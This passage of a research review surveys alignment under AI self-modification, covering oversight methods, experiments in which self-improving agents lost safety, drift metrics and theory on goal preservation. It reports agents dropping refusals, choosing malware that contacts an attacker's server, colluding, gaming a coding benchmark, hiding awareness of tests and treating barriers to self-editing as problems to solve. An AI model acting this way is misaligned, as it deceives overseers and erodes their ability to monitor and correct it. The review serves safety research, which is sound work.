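The principles change too. Anthropic trains later models on revised versions of its constitution, and has committed to updating the public text to match within 90 days of deploying those models. Revision lets people correct mistakes in the text, but it makes drift harder to detect, because testers need to know whether a successor that behaves differently has drifted or is following the revised principles.

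### Reflective and unreflective alignment

Neither feedback nor written principles determine what a system would do if it could choose its own preferences. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) call alignment reflectively stable if a system that can modify itself chooses to stay aligned to the same goals. Unreflective alignment lacks that stability and may last only until the system examines its goals. RLHF does not aim for reflective stability. The paper asks whether the alignment RLHF produces would last long enough for people to hand alignment research over to AI.

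They thought it might fail because long tasks require an agent to step back when one approach doesn't work and choose another. An agent has a stack of goals, with the general ones at the top. It might want to help its developers by speeding up their website, and to do that by shrinking the images on the home page. If it finds that the images are already small, it should look for another way to speed up the site.

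Lucassen and colleagues propose the counterfactual priority change criterion as a test for when an agent should step back. At each level of the stack, the agent asks whether replanning from there, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. If so, it should step back at once. Stepping back earlier wastes time rediscovering the existing plan, and stepping back later wastes time on a plan the agent will abandon.

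The criterion also applies to the top of the stack. If the agent would give up helping its developers after thinking the matter through, then replanning from that level would change its next action. An agent following the criterion would therefore replan and become misaligned. Lucassen and colleagues don't expect agents to follow the criterion exactly, since constant replanning is slow, but they predict that more capable agents will follow it more closely.

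This danger requires an agent that steps back in roughly this way and has preferences it would revise on reflection. The researchers looked for both in OpenAI models of the time. In the main experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 solved quadratic equations. They were told to start by factoring, which suits only some equations, and to switch to the quadratic formula if necessary. The researchers cut each solution off at every 50 characters and asked the model whether it should change its approach. A model that followed the criterion perfectly would answer yes only at the point where it actually switched. GPT-4's rate of yes answers rose clearly just before the switch, while GPT-3.5-turbo's showed no such pattern.

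This evidence is thin. The researchers chose arbitrarily among several wordings of the question that produced quite different answers. They also meant to use only equations that do not factor, but both sample solutions in the paper use equations that do. For example, 5*x*² − 50*x* + 125 factors as 5(*x* − 5)². The model found this factorization, then switched to the quadratic formula anyway.

In another experiment, four models had to find the best of three levers with noisy payouts. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but no model reliably settled on the best lever, and performance showed no obvious trend with capability.

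The researchers measured unstable preferences by asking models which of two cards they would rather have in the game Dominion and looking for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed one out, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, under all six wordings of the question, and GPT-3.5-turbo did not. Fewer cycles might mean that capable models are approaching a stable set of preferences that includes accepting correction. Or these models might be on the way to resisting correction, if resistance appears only once nearly all the contradictions are gone. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Fixing a contradiction about cards is also good play, so it is weak evidence about whether a model would revise its commitment to honesty.

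The 800 hours of research by Claude agents suggest that agents have since become much better at long tasks, so they have probably become better at stepping back too. The newer evidence on preferences is more reassuring, but limited. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts over 54 runs. Three values appeared across all the models, and were already in the first prompt each model adopted. GPT-4o kept the vocabulary of these values through more than 100 rewrites, but a blind judge could not tell its changes apart, so it may have changed very little. The weights also stayed the same, which may explain the stability. As the paper acknowledges, stable stated values do not guarantee aligned behaviour.

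### Behavioural evaluations

Behavioural evaluations put a model in a situation and record what it does. They still find serious faults in models that are not changing. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels for AI monitoring.

Developers sometimes apply such evidence to the next version by analogy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, partly from the company's experience with earlier models, that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also says this could be wrong, for example if capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, or if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The analogy is reasonable when people build each generation in much the same way. It is weaker when a system rewrites its training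 process, because the earlier evidence comes from models produced by a different process.

So developers would have to repeat the evaluations every round, and could add two kinds of test. The first compares versions to find differences. Pope proposes collecting many conversations from the old and new models, grouping them by subject, and having a language model label the groups. If 90% of the texts in a group labelled "positive statements about geese" come from the new model, training has probably made it more positive about geese. This can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. Testers should compare each version with the original as well as with its predecessor, since 50 changes too small to notice can add up to a large one.

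The other kind of test measures whether the system still responds to correction. Wang and colleagues suggest giving each version the same small batch of corrections and measuring how much its general behaviour changes. A version that behaves well but barely responds to the corrections would fail. Testers could do this on a copy so that the working system isn't changed.

All this takes time and a steady supply of new tests. If the system selects its successor's training data, that data can include old test questions, and a good score may then mean only that the successor was trained on the answers.

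### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers often study a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. If a model recognises a test and behaves well only because it is being tested, its activations might still show this.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that translates activations into ordinary text. One model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so a description that omits something important tends to score badly. Training does not directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

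Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the tool helped researchers find the training data that caused this. Such a finding remains useful after the model changes, because developers can keep that data out of later rounds of training.

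The tool is tied to one model because both of its parts start as copies of that model, and training fits them to its activations. The tool might still work after a small update, but after a large one the same activations could mean something else. Developers would have to check it every round and often retrain it, which means running reinforcement learning on two more models as large as the original. People would then have to validate the new descriptions.

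Interpretability is becoming more necessary as other methods weaken. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks, but now concentrates on safety work that could help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's production monitors already use tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*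 (2025).

If interpretability tools cannot yet be the main defence for a fixed model, they cannot be for one that changes faster than researchers can refit the tools. They could still support other checks. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* disputes the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, and suggests methods that use only a model's observable behaviour.

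### Oversight of a stronger model by a weaker one

As models become more capable than the people and systems checking them, developers need a way for a weaker overseer to supervise a stronger model. The overseer might grade the model's answers, giving it imperfect grades to learn from, or read its work and flag anything suspicious. Developers can measure how well either method works by testing it on problems with known answers.

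A measurement of how well an overseer catches a system's faults applies to a particular gap in ability between the two. When the system improves itself, the gap widens, and an overseer that used to catch most faults may miss them. Results can also fail to transfer between models of different sizes, as happened with the Claude agents' work on weak supervision.

To keep the gap between overseer and model small, developers could promote each version to overseer once they have checked it, so that version 7 supervises version 8. But if version 7 has a hidden fault that affects its judgement, every later approval becomes doubtful. Developers could limit the damage by having people and older, well-tested models check a sample of each overseer's decisions. This adds work every round, and the older models will understand less and less of what they check.

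A system can also oversee itself, which removes the gap between system and overseer. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess the safety of each conversation just after responding. On Claude Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of the rest. The method needs only a short instruction and a few words of output, and it improves as the model does.

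But Zhang and colleagues were looking for misuse by users. In a self-modifying system, the model itself may be the source of harm, and a bad change could corrupt both its behaviour and its assessments. The 78% figure also measures agreement with another classifier, so it would not reveal a harm that both miss.

The table treats oversight by a fixed overseer, a renewed overseer and the system itself as separate methods, because self-modification affects them differently.

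| Method | Does it carry over? | Main cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | If repeated each round | Raters' time; the system must still respond to correction |
| Written principles | The text does; the training must be repeated each round | People must check how each version interprets the text |
| Behavioural evaluations | If repeated each round | Testing time and a supply of new tests |
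| Interpretability | If repeated each round | Refitting and validating the tools |
| Fixed, weaker overseer | No, once the gap in ability grows too wide | Old accuracy figures no longer apply |
| Overseer renewed each round | If repeated each round | A fault in one overseer casts doubt on later approvals |
| Self-grading or self-assessment | No | One bad change can corrupt both the behaviour and the grades |
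| Learning guarantee with a capacity cap | Yes, under its assumptions | The system must be unable to edit the cap |

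## What happens to alignment when today's systems modify themselves?

Since 2025, researchers have run AI agents through rounds of self-modification and compared their behaviour before and after. In most experiments the agents became less safe, although nobody was attacking them and most of what they learned from was harmless. The size and speed of the decline depended on which layer of the agent changed, and a few setups showed no decline.

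In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined "misevolution" for self-improvement that takes an agent in a direction its developers did not intend. Their study covered the most layers of an agent, looking for misevolution in its weights, memory, tools and workflow (the steps it follows to handle a task).

### Training on self-made exercises

Most of the retrained models in the study came from Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems and then solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. Nothing in this process concerns safety, yet every retrained model handled harmful requests less safely than the model it started from.

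Shao and colleagues trained two small models this way for 200 steps and tested them on 400 harmful requests every 10 steps. The models' safety declined gradually throughout the run.

Several of the starting models were base models, which have learned to predict text but lack the full safety training of a commercial assistant, so they had less alignment to lose. But Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had that training, also became less safe after it practised on machine-generated planning tasks. SEAgent, the screen-operating agent, completed unsafe tasks at a higher rate after it evolved. It stopped refusing harmful instructions that it had refused before and began clicking on phishing sites it used to avoid.

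The researchers tried to repair one Absolute Zero model with a short round of safety training. The share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Longer safety training might have done better, but developers can't assume that a short round will restore the safety lost during self-training.

### Learning from experience

An agent can become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B fix ordinary software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies for later use. The agent refused 99.4% of 160 requests for malicious code before this process, but only 54.4% when given its own strategies. Telling it to treat the strategies as references and decide for itself raised refusals to only 66.9%.

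Memory can also fail suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service rounds, an agent behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. A plausible cause appears in the logs: the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The exact timing means little because the test used only ten queries at a time. Unlike a gradual decline, a collapse like this gives testers almost no warning.

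In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) examined how much experience it takes to override training, starting with a single agent seeking reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write and run code when solving maths problems. They trained one version with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and another with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same problem against each other.

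The model then lost 0.7 points for running code and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On a hard problem, running code therefore improves the expected score if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. On easy problems, which the model could solve without code, running it lowered the score by half a point.

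The model solved up to five easy problems before a hard one, reading a record of its earlier choices and rewards each time. The GRPO version used code on 57.3% of the hard problems when it had seen no easy ones first, but on only 17.2% after five easy ones, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The accuracy of the version without the extra training fell from 54.8% to 50.3%, which left it more accurate than both trained versions.

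In this experiment, "alignment" means a trained habit of running code, and the agent was instructed to maximise its reward. The result shows that a handful of experiences can outweigh such a habit. It is weaker evidence that they could outweigh a model's refusal to help with fraud, which developers train much more heavily.

The same researchers also studied imitation within a group. Eight agents decided in each round whether to collude. If enough did, the colluders' capital grew by 20%; otherwise, they lost 20%. Everyone then saw what the others had chosen and earned. When success required four colluders, training against collusion lowered the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and to 35.7% with GRPO. But the rates rose over three rounds as agents saw that collusion was profitable. In one group of GRPO-trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second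 and all eight in the third.

When success required six or eight colluders, the early attempts failed and collusion fell, often almost to zero. So experience can strengthen or weaken trained behaviour, depending on what the environment rewards. The word "collusion" also makes the behaviour sound worse than it was. In one scenario, the agents were deciding whether to invest in a shared pool that paid everybody. Investing broke no rule and only went against the preference that training had given them.

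The result was more encouraging in a bargaining game, where agents on two sides negotiated a number, such as a city's night-time noise limit. An agent violated its role if it failed to push the number in its own side's direction. Over six rounds, violations rose for GPT-4.1-mini and the original Qwen model but stayed low for the DPO-trained version. Han and colleagues changed only the history the models read, so deleting that history would have undone the damage in all three games.

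### New tools, workflows and code

Shao and colleagues tested the tools that models write for themselves by giving eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair prompted the model to write a tool, such as one that unpacks archive files. In the second, the model could reuse the tool where security mattered, such as on an archive rigged to overwrite a system file. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. About half of these failures came from a flaw in the tool and the rest from careless use of a sound one. The experiment had no comparison group that wrote fresh code for every task, so it does not show how much of the danger came from reuse.

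Agents can also adopt tools from outside sources. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular open-source projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.28% of the time. When the instructions told it to check first whether a project was safe, it refused 69% of the time. Much of this weakness therefore came from not checking, which a developer can partly fix by adding one sentence to the instructions.

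The failure in the workflow experiment is harder to guard against. A program spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow for coding tasks, and the share of malicious code requests the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Someone reviewing the new workflow would have had little reason to object, since it only told the agent to write three solutions independently and pick the best. But when the request was for malware, the "best" solution tended to be the most complete one. In one case, the agent passed over a program that only printed messages imitating an attack and chose one that communicated with an attacker's server.

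The best-known system that edits its own code is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025. It rewrites the software around a language model, tests each new version on programming problems, and keeps an archive of versions to build on. The language model itself stays fixed. Over 80 rounds, the system raised its score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, from 20% to 50%. Its developers also reported a case in which it raised its score by gaming the measure without solving the underlying problem.

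### Separating self-modification from chance

An agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task, so a failure after self-modification might have happened without it. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate failures caused by self-modification from this ordinary variation, using a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records.

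Each of their 48 test sequences starts with five ordinary tasks, during which the agent may rewrite one layer: its standing instructions, its handling of memory, or its tools. The researchers then freeze the agent and give it five tasks that it can complete safely or unsafely. A copy that never modified itself attempts the same five. The researchers attribute a failure to self-modification only if the copy stayed safe and a language model judge could trace the failure to an earlier update. In one such update, an agent took a tool that hid sensitive details by default and rewrote it to hide them only on request.

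The self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), and the unmodified copies failed none. But the researchers revised each test up to five times, looking for a version that the modified agent would fail and the copy would pass. This selection largely explains the copies' perfect score. The figures are proof that such failures exist, but weak evidence of how common they are.

A better guide is the full set of 3,435 test versions they tried along the way:

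| Outcome on the same test version | Number |
|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 591 |
| Only the self-modifying agent failed | 514 |
| Only the unmodified copy failed | 242 |
| Neither failed | 2,088 |

The self-modifying agents failed 32% of the time and the copies 24%. When only one of the two failed, it was the self-modifying agent about twice as often as the copy. A split that uneven would be very unlikely if self-modification made no difference. But in 242 cases only the copy failed, so one paired comparison can't settle the cause of one failure. The totals probably exaggerate the effect, because the search favoured tests that the modified agent would fail, and many of the versions are rewordings of each other.

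The self-modifying agents became more useful, completing 47.2% of the tasks in the selected tests, against 35.7% for the copies. Changes to tools were the most dangerous, with failures in 55.8% of those tests, compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory. The harm from changed tools was also the hardest to detect. A monitor that read one model's written reasoning caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those from changed tools, because the reasoning could look ordinary while the fault was in the code.

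Das and colleagues can attribute a failure to the agent's self-modification as a whole, but not firmly to a single update. That would require comparing the agent with one that is identical except for that update. Rolling back only the bad change would require knowing which update caused the failure.

### Measuring drift

Developers who want an automatic halt need a number that tells them when to trigger it. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index that compares a system's current answers with its original ones:

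GDI = 0.38*M* + 0.29*D* + 0.21*S* + 0.12*V*

*M* is the change in meaning, estimated by converting both texts into lists of numbers and measuring the angle between the lists. *D* is the change in the overall spread of recent answers, *S* the change in structure, such as length and layout, and *V* the change in vocabulary. The researchers fitted the weights to examples that people had labelled as drifted or not. Self-improvement stops if the index passes 0.44, if an answer breaks every rule on an explicit list, if quality seems likely to fall back, or if quality levels off.

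They tested this on Qwen3-8B, with 63 tasks each in programming, school mathematics and truthful question answering, for up to 20 cycles. Quality rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, and the system broke no rules in either. In question answering, it rose by only 3.8%, and the system broke rules 170 times, most often by making things up. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three areas.

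Sahoo and colleagues divide the improvement in quality by the drift to measure how much the system gains for each unit of drift. This ratio was close to 1 at first and fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the second or third cycle, so later gains came with more drift. Truthfulness had the lowest average ratio, at 0.60, against about 0.67 for programming and mathematics. However, these averages do not fit the published formula. Dividing the reported gains by the reported drift gives about 0.07 for truthfulness, 0.38 for programming and 0.35 for mathematics. Truthfulness comes last either way, but on the second set of figures its drift per unit of gain is about five times that of the other two, rather than slightly higher.

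It is also unclear whether the safeguards prevented anything, since the researchers never ran the system without them. They report conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The system improved itself only by revising its answers in response to new prompts, which is a very mild form of self-modification.

More fundamentally, the index measures change rather than harm. It rises when a system replaces a wrong answer with a right one, because the meaning has shifted. The researchers acknowledge that it also stays near zero if a system is misaligned from the start and remains so. A halt that relied on the index could therefore stop good changes and let a constant fault continue.

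### Do models stop modifying themselves?

A system that reliably stopped by itself would need an external halt less often. *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, which provided the evidence that models keep the same value words through many rewrites, also recorded when each model stopped. Six models started with an empty prompt. In each round, a model drafted a new prompt for itself, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted the draft, abandoned it or declared itself finished. In some runs the model had no assigned goal, in some it was asked to make itself happier, and in some it was asked to make itself better. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

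| Model | Stopped with no goal | Stopped when asked to be happier | Stopped when asked to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Both Claude models stopped every time, after about three rounds on average. GPT-4o stopped in one of nine runs, and in one run that the experimenter extended, it was still rewriting its prompt after 101 rounds. Of the three instructions, the request to become better is the closest to recursive self-improvement, and it produced the fewest stops. Excluding the Claude models, only one run in twelve stopped on its own under that instruction.

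With three runs per cell, the exact rates are unreliable, but the contrast between Claude and GPT-4o is too large to dismiss. Its meaning is less clear. Nobody told the models to stop, but they had a tool for stopping and instructions that described it as acceptable. The Claude models stopped because they could find nothing more to improve. A model that stops for this reason might continue much longer on a task with more room for progress, and might not stop when a person asks it to.

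The models that continued often achieved nothing. In its fiftieth round, GPT-4o called a rewrite a "remarkable evolution", though it had mainly swapped adjectives and headings, changing "Innovative" to "Pioneering", for example. To check whether such changes mattered, the experimenter took questions from the models' own tests and generated one answer with the old prompt and one with the new. A judge chose between the two without knowing which was which, then chose again with the order reversed. A preference counted only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

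None of GPT-4o's new prompts beat the old one in 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1's new prompt lost to the old one eight times and won three times, with seven undecided. Claude Opus did best, winning seven of ten, but five of those wins came from its first prompt, which competed against no prompt. Each model judged its own prompts, so the audit shows whether a model can tell its own versions apart but does not establish which version is better. In 631 notes explaining their decisions, no model considered that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance.

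GPT-5.1 adopted changes that it rejected when it compared the results blind. This matters for anyone who would let a system decide whether its own changes are improvements.

The value words were less constant than the overall result suggests. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model at some point dropped all its vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. In one run, Claude Sonnet cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The prompt no longer mentioned helpfulness, but the model was probably still helpful because its training had not changed. When the experimenter asked five of the models about their values without any prompt, each model's answers resembled its own later prompts more than those of the other models.

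This is evidence that the stability comes from the weights, so it may not last when the weights change, as they did when the Absolute Zero models became less safe. The experiment also did not test whether a model with a rewritten prompt would still refuse a harmful request.

### Long runs and successors

The experiments changed and measured such different things that their percentages are not comparable, but the experiments themselves can be compared by layer.

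| Layer changed | Study | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | *When LLMs Modify Themselves* | 1 to 101 rounds | Value words mostly persisted; behaviour on safety untested |
| Prompts for revising answers | Sahoo and colleagues | Up to 20 cycles | Drift stayed under the limit; truthfulness cost most |
| History of choices and rewards | Han and colleagues | 3 to 6 rounds | Trained behaviour often eroded, but not always |
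| Memory | Shao and colleagues | 3 rounds; 100 in the refund simulation | Refusals nearly halved; one sudden collapse |
| Instructions, memory or tools | Das and colleagues | 5 tasks | More failures than in unmodified copies; tools worst |
| Workflow | Shao and colleagues | 20 rounds | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |
| Code | Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 rounds | Large gain in skill; one reported case of gaming |
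| Weights | Shao and colleagues | 200 training steps | Gradual loss of safety |

Together, these results support premise 3 of the argument for a halt, that prosaic methods do not guarantee that a change preserves a tested property. The evidence covers ordinary, useful changes over a few rounds, at nearly every layer. The partial repairs also show that a developer who notices the problem can often recover some of the loss, at least if the system stays unchanged for long enough.

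A short record without harmful changes is weak evidence of long-term safety. Suppose a system gets through 20 rounds of self-modification without a harmful change, and every round carries the same independent risk. That record is still compatible with a risk of 14% per round, because a system with that risk would have a 5% chance of getting through all 20 rounds without a harmful change. By the same standard, a record of 101 such rounds would still be compatible with a risk of about 3% per round, which gives a 95% chance of at least one harmful change in the next 100 rounds.

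Extrapolating from the bad results is no safer. The decline during self-training might have continued after step 200, or it might have levelled off, as the drift in Sahoo and colleagues' experiment did after three to five cycles. Collusion rose or fell depending on one setting of the game. Researchers would have to run longer sequences to find out whether these trends continue, and retraining a large model a few hundred times costs far more than rewriting a prompt a few hundred times.

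None of the experiments had a system build a successor that then built another. Absolute Zero comes closest, since the model writes its own exercises, but people designed the training procedure and it stayed the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine passes its improved code from one version to the next, but every version runs on the same language model, so changes in the model's dispositions can't build up. A system that designs its successor could also change the training procedure, and the successor might be capable enough to recognise a safety test, which few of the models in these studies had much reason or ability to do.

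The researchers also kept control of the experiments throughout. They held copies of the original systems, set the number of rounds, and could end any run at any time. In the prompt-rewriting experiment, 23 of the 54 runs ended only because they reached an outside limit.

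## Could a self-modifying system preserve its own goals?

A system that preserved its own goals through every change would provide the guarantee that prosaic methods lack, and nobody would need to halt it to keep it aligned. Some theorists expect any sufficiently intelligent system to do this without being told to. Their argument is simple but holds only under strict conditions.

### The argument for goal preservation

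The best-known argument that a self-modifying system would try to preserve its goals comes from a ten-minute conference talk in March 2008. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve some goal. Changing its own software is unusually important because it affects everything the system does afterwards. A better algorithm would help it permanently, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But if a change altered its goal, all its future versions would work towards something else, which would be a lasting loss by its present standards. The system should therefore study itself closely before editing anything, and reject changes to its goal.

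Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books. An arsonist suggests that it adopt the goal of burning them. If the agent agreed, its later self would destroy the books it now wants to protect, so it has a reason to refuse.

To protect a goal, a system has to know what the goal is, but developers may leave it implicit in a complicated algorithm. Omohundro expected the system to write the goal out as a utility function, which scores every outcome by how desirable it is. One reason is that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting fuel. A system examining its own structure would try to remove such loops.

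This step is weaker than the rest of the argument. A system whose three preferences form a loop has no single utility function to preserve. It has to drop one of the preferences, and they don't determine which. So a system could change its goals while clarifying them, before it had any fixed goal to protect.

Omohundro also named three exceptions, in which a system might change its own goals. First, its utility function might refer to its own stored copy, for instance by rewarding time during which that copy has the value zero. Second, the utility function might take up so much memory that deleting parts of it is worthwhile. He thought both cases unlikely. Third, an agent in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge, even though taking revenge would set back its other goals, and show this desire to its rivals so that they leave it alone. Changing goals could therefore be sensible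 if several powerful systems compete.

Omohundro was pessimistic about halting self-modification. He argued that if self-modification serves a system's goal, the system will treat any barrier around its code as a problem to solve. Developers might give it an aversion to editing itself, but it could build another agent to run the forbidden computations, or add a new layer of software and edit that instead. He thought it better to accept self-improvement and design the systems carefully. The paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), makes the slightly weaker claim that drives are tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, which leaves designers some room to intervene.

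### How an agent evaluates its future

Whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it evaluates the future, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, the agent acts, receives an observation, and acts again. At each step its utility function *u* gives a score between 0 and 1 to everything that has happened so far. The agent cares less about later scores, multiplying a score *k* steps away by *γ*ᵏ, where *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. It values its future as

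*V* = E[Σ *γ*ᵏ *u*(*h*ₖ)]

Here *h*ₖ is the history *k* steps from now, and E is the average over what might happen if the agent follows a given policy, or way of acting. The largest possible value is 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 when *γ* is 0.9.

Each action also includes a choice of utility function for the next step. The agent can keep the old one or install any other. Three kinds of agent differ in which utility function and which policy they use to work out *V*:

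- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts that a changed version of itself will act differently.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, for illustration, that *γ* is 0.9 and the agent's average reward per step is 0.6 while it tries to win and 0.1 once it stops trying.

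| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the rewrite | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent expects a perfect score at every step if it changes its goal, so it does. In the worst case, it would then act only to survive and keep receiving its scores, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent rates the options equally and could ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent expects the change to yield 0.6 for the current step but only 0.9 for all later steps combined, because its future self would play badly, so it keeps its goal.

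Everitt and colleagues defined a realistic agent as one that evaluates its future correctly. They proved that if such an agent starts with the best possible policy, every later version will act as well as the first would have in the same situation, judged by the original utility function. The agent can still make useful changes to itself, such as speeding up its code. They call its good performance "nearly tautological" because of how they defined the agent.

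The theorem assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and knows what each self-modification will do, and that neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on the modifications. The model also leaves out changes that people make to the agent, and it doesn't rule out the agent tampering with what it observes. A realistic chess agent would leave its utility function alone, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

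Present systems are far from meeting these conditions. A system can protect its goals only if it controls and understands its own changes. The models trained with Absolute Zero became less willing to refuse harmful requests because a training algorithm adjusted their weights, not because they considered the change and accepted it. Nothing in the process checked whether the new model would share the old one's goals.

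### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Some philosophers doubt that a perfectly rational agent has to protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. But they argue that an agent that drops a goal at no point fails to pursue a goal it has, because it pursues the goal until the change and no longer has it afterwards.

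A critic tested this with a simplified version of one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that her interest in the wall will vanish overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal on the first day. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants to paint, so she doesn't. The critic thinks she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is giving up something she needs for it.

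The critic is right about agents like the realistic one, which by construction cares now about what happens later. Southan and colleagues are right that an agent can have a goal in a weaker sense, pursuing it only while it has it. Intelligence alone doesn't settle which kind of agent a training process will produce. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that decision theory gives agents a bias towards preserving their desires, even if those desires are picked at random. That is a reason to expect some goal preservation, but for a system to keep its goals through a thousand rounds of self-modification, preservation would need to be nearly certain in each round.

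### How small errors can grow

No real system chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the model of Everitt and colleagues but lets the agent fall short of the best choice by a small amount, *ε*. It finds that the resulting harm can grow exponentially.

The proof uses a simple world with two actions. One action earns 1 point at each step and the other earns 0, so the agent should always take the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking it gives a value of 10. Suppose the agent's plan may fall short of that value by at most 0.1, or 1%.

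Now consider an agent that replaces itself with a new version at every step. The first 44 versions take the good action, and all the later ones take the bad action. At the start, the agent sees a loss that begins 44 steps away and discounts it to 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, which is just under 0.1. The plan therefore meets the 1% standard. But the loss looms larger as it gets closer:

| Step | Loss in future value, out of 10 |
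|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0.3 |
| 23 | 1.0 |
| 34 | 3.1 |
| 45 | 10 |

In general, the expected loss at step *t* can be as large as *ε*/*γ*ᵗ⁻¹, until it reaches the maximum possible loss. An agent that could not replace itself would fall at most 0.1 short at every step, so it would never reach that maximum. A more patient agent would last longer. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same 1% tolerance, it would have to keep behaving well for 459 steps.

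The cause is discounting, which makes damage in the distant future look trivial until it arrives. This matters a great deal if developers added the discount only because planning far ahead takes too much computing, though, as Tětek and colleagues point out, it doesn't matter to someone who really cares that little about the future.

An agent that deliberately turns bad at step 45 is contrived, but the same pattern can arise more naturally. For example, a coding agent might delete a slow test to save a few minutes each round, then badly need that test fifty rounds later. The exponential figure is a worst case. Tětek and colleagues show that starting with only a small error guarantees very little about later versions, not that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this way.

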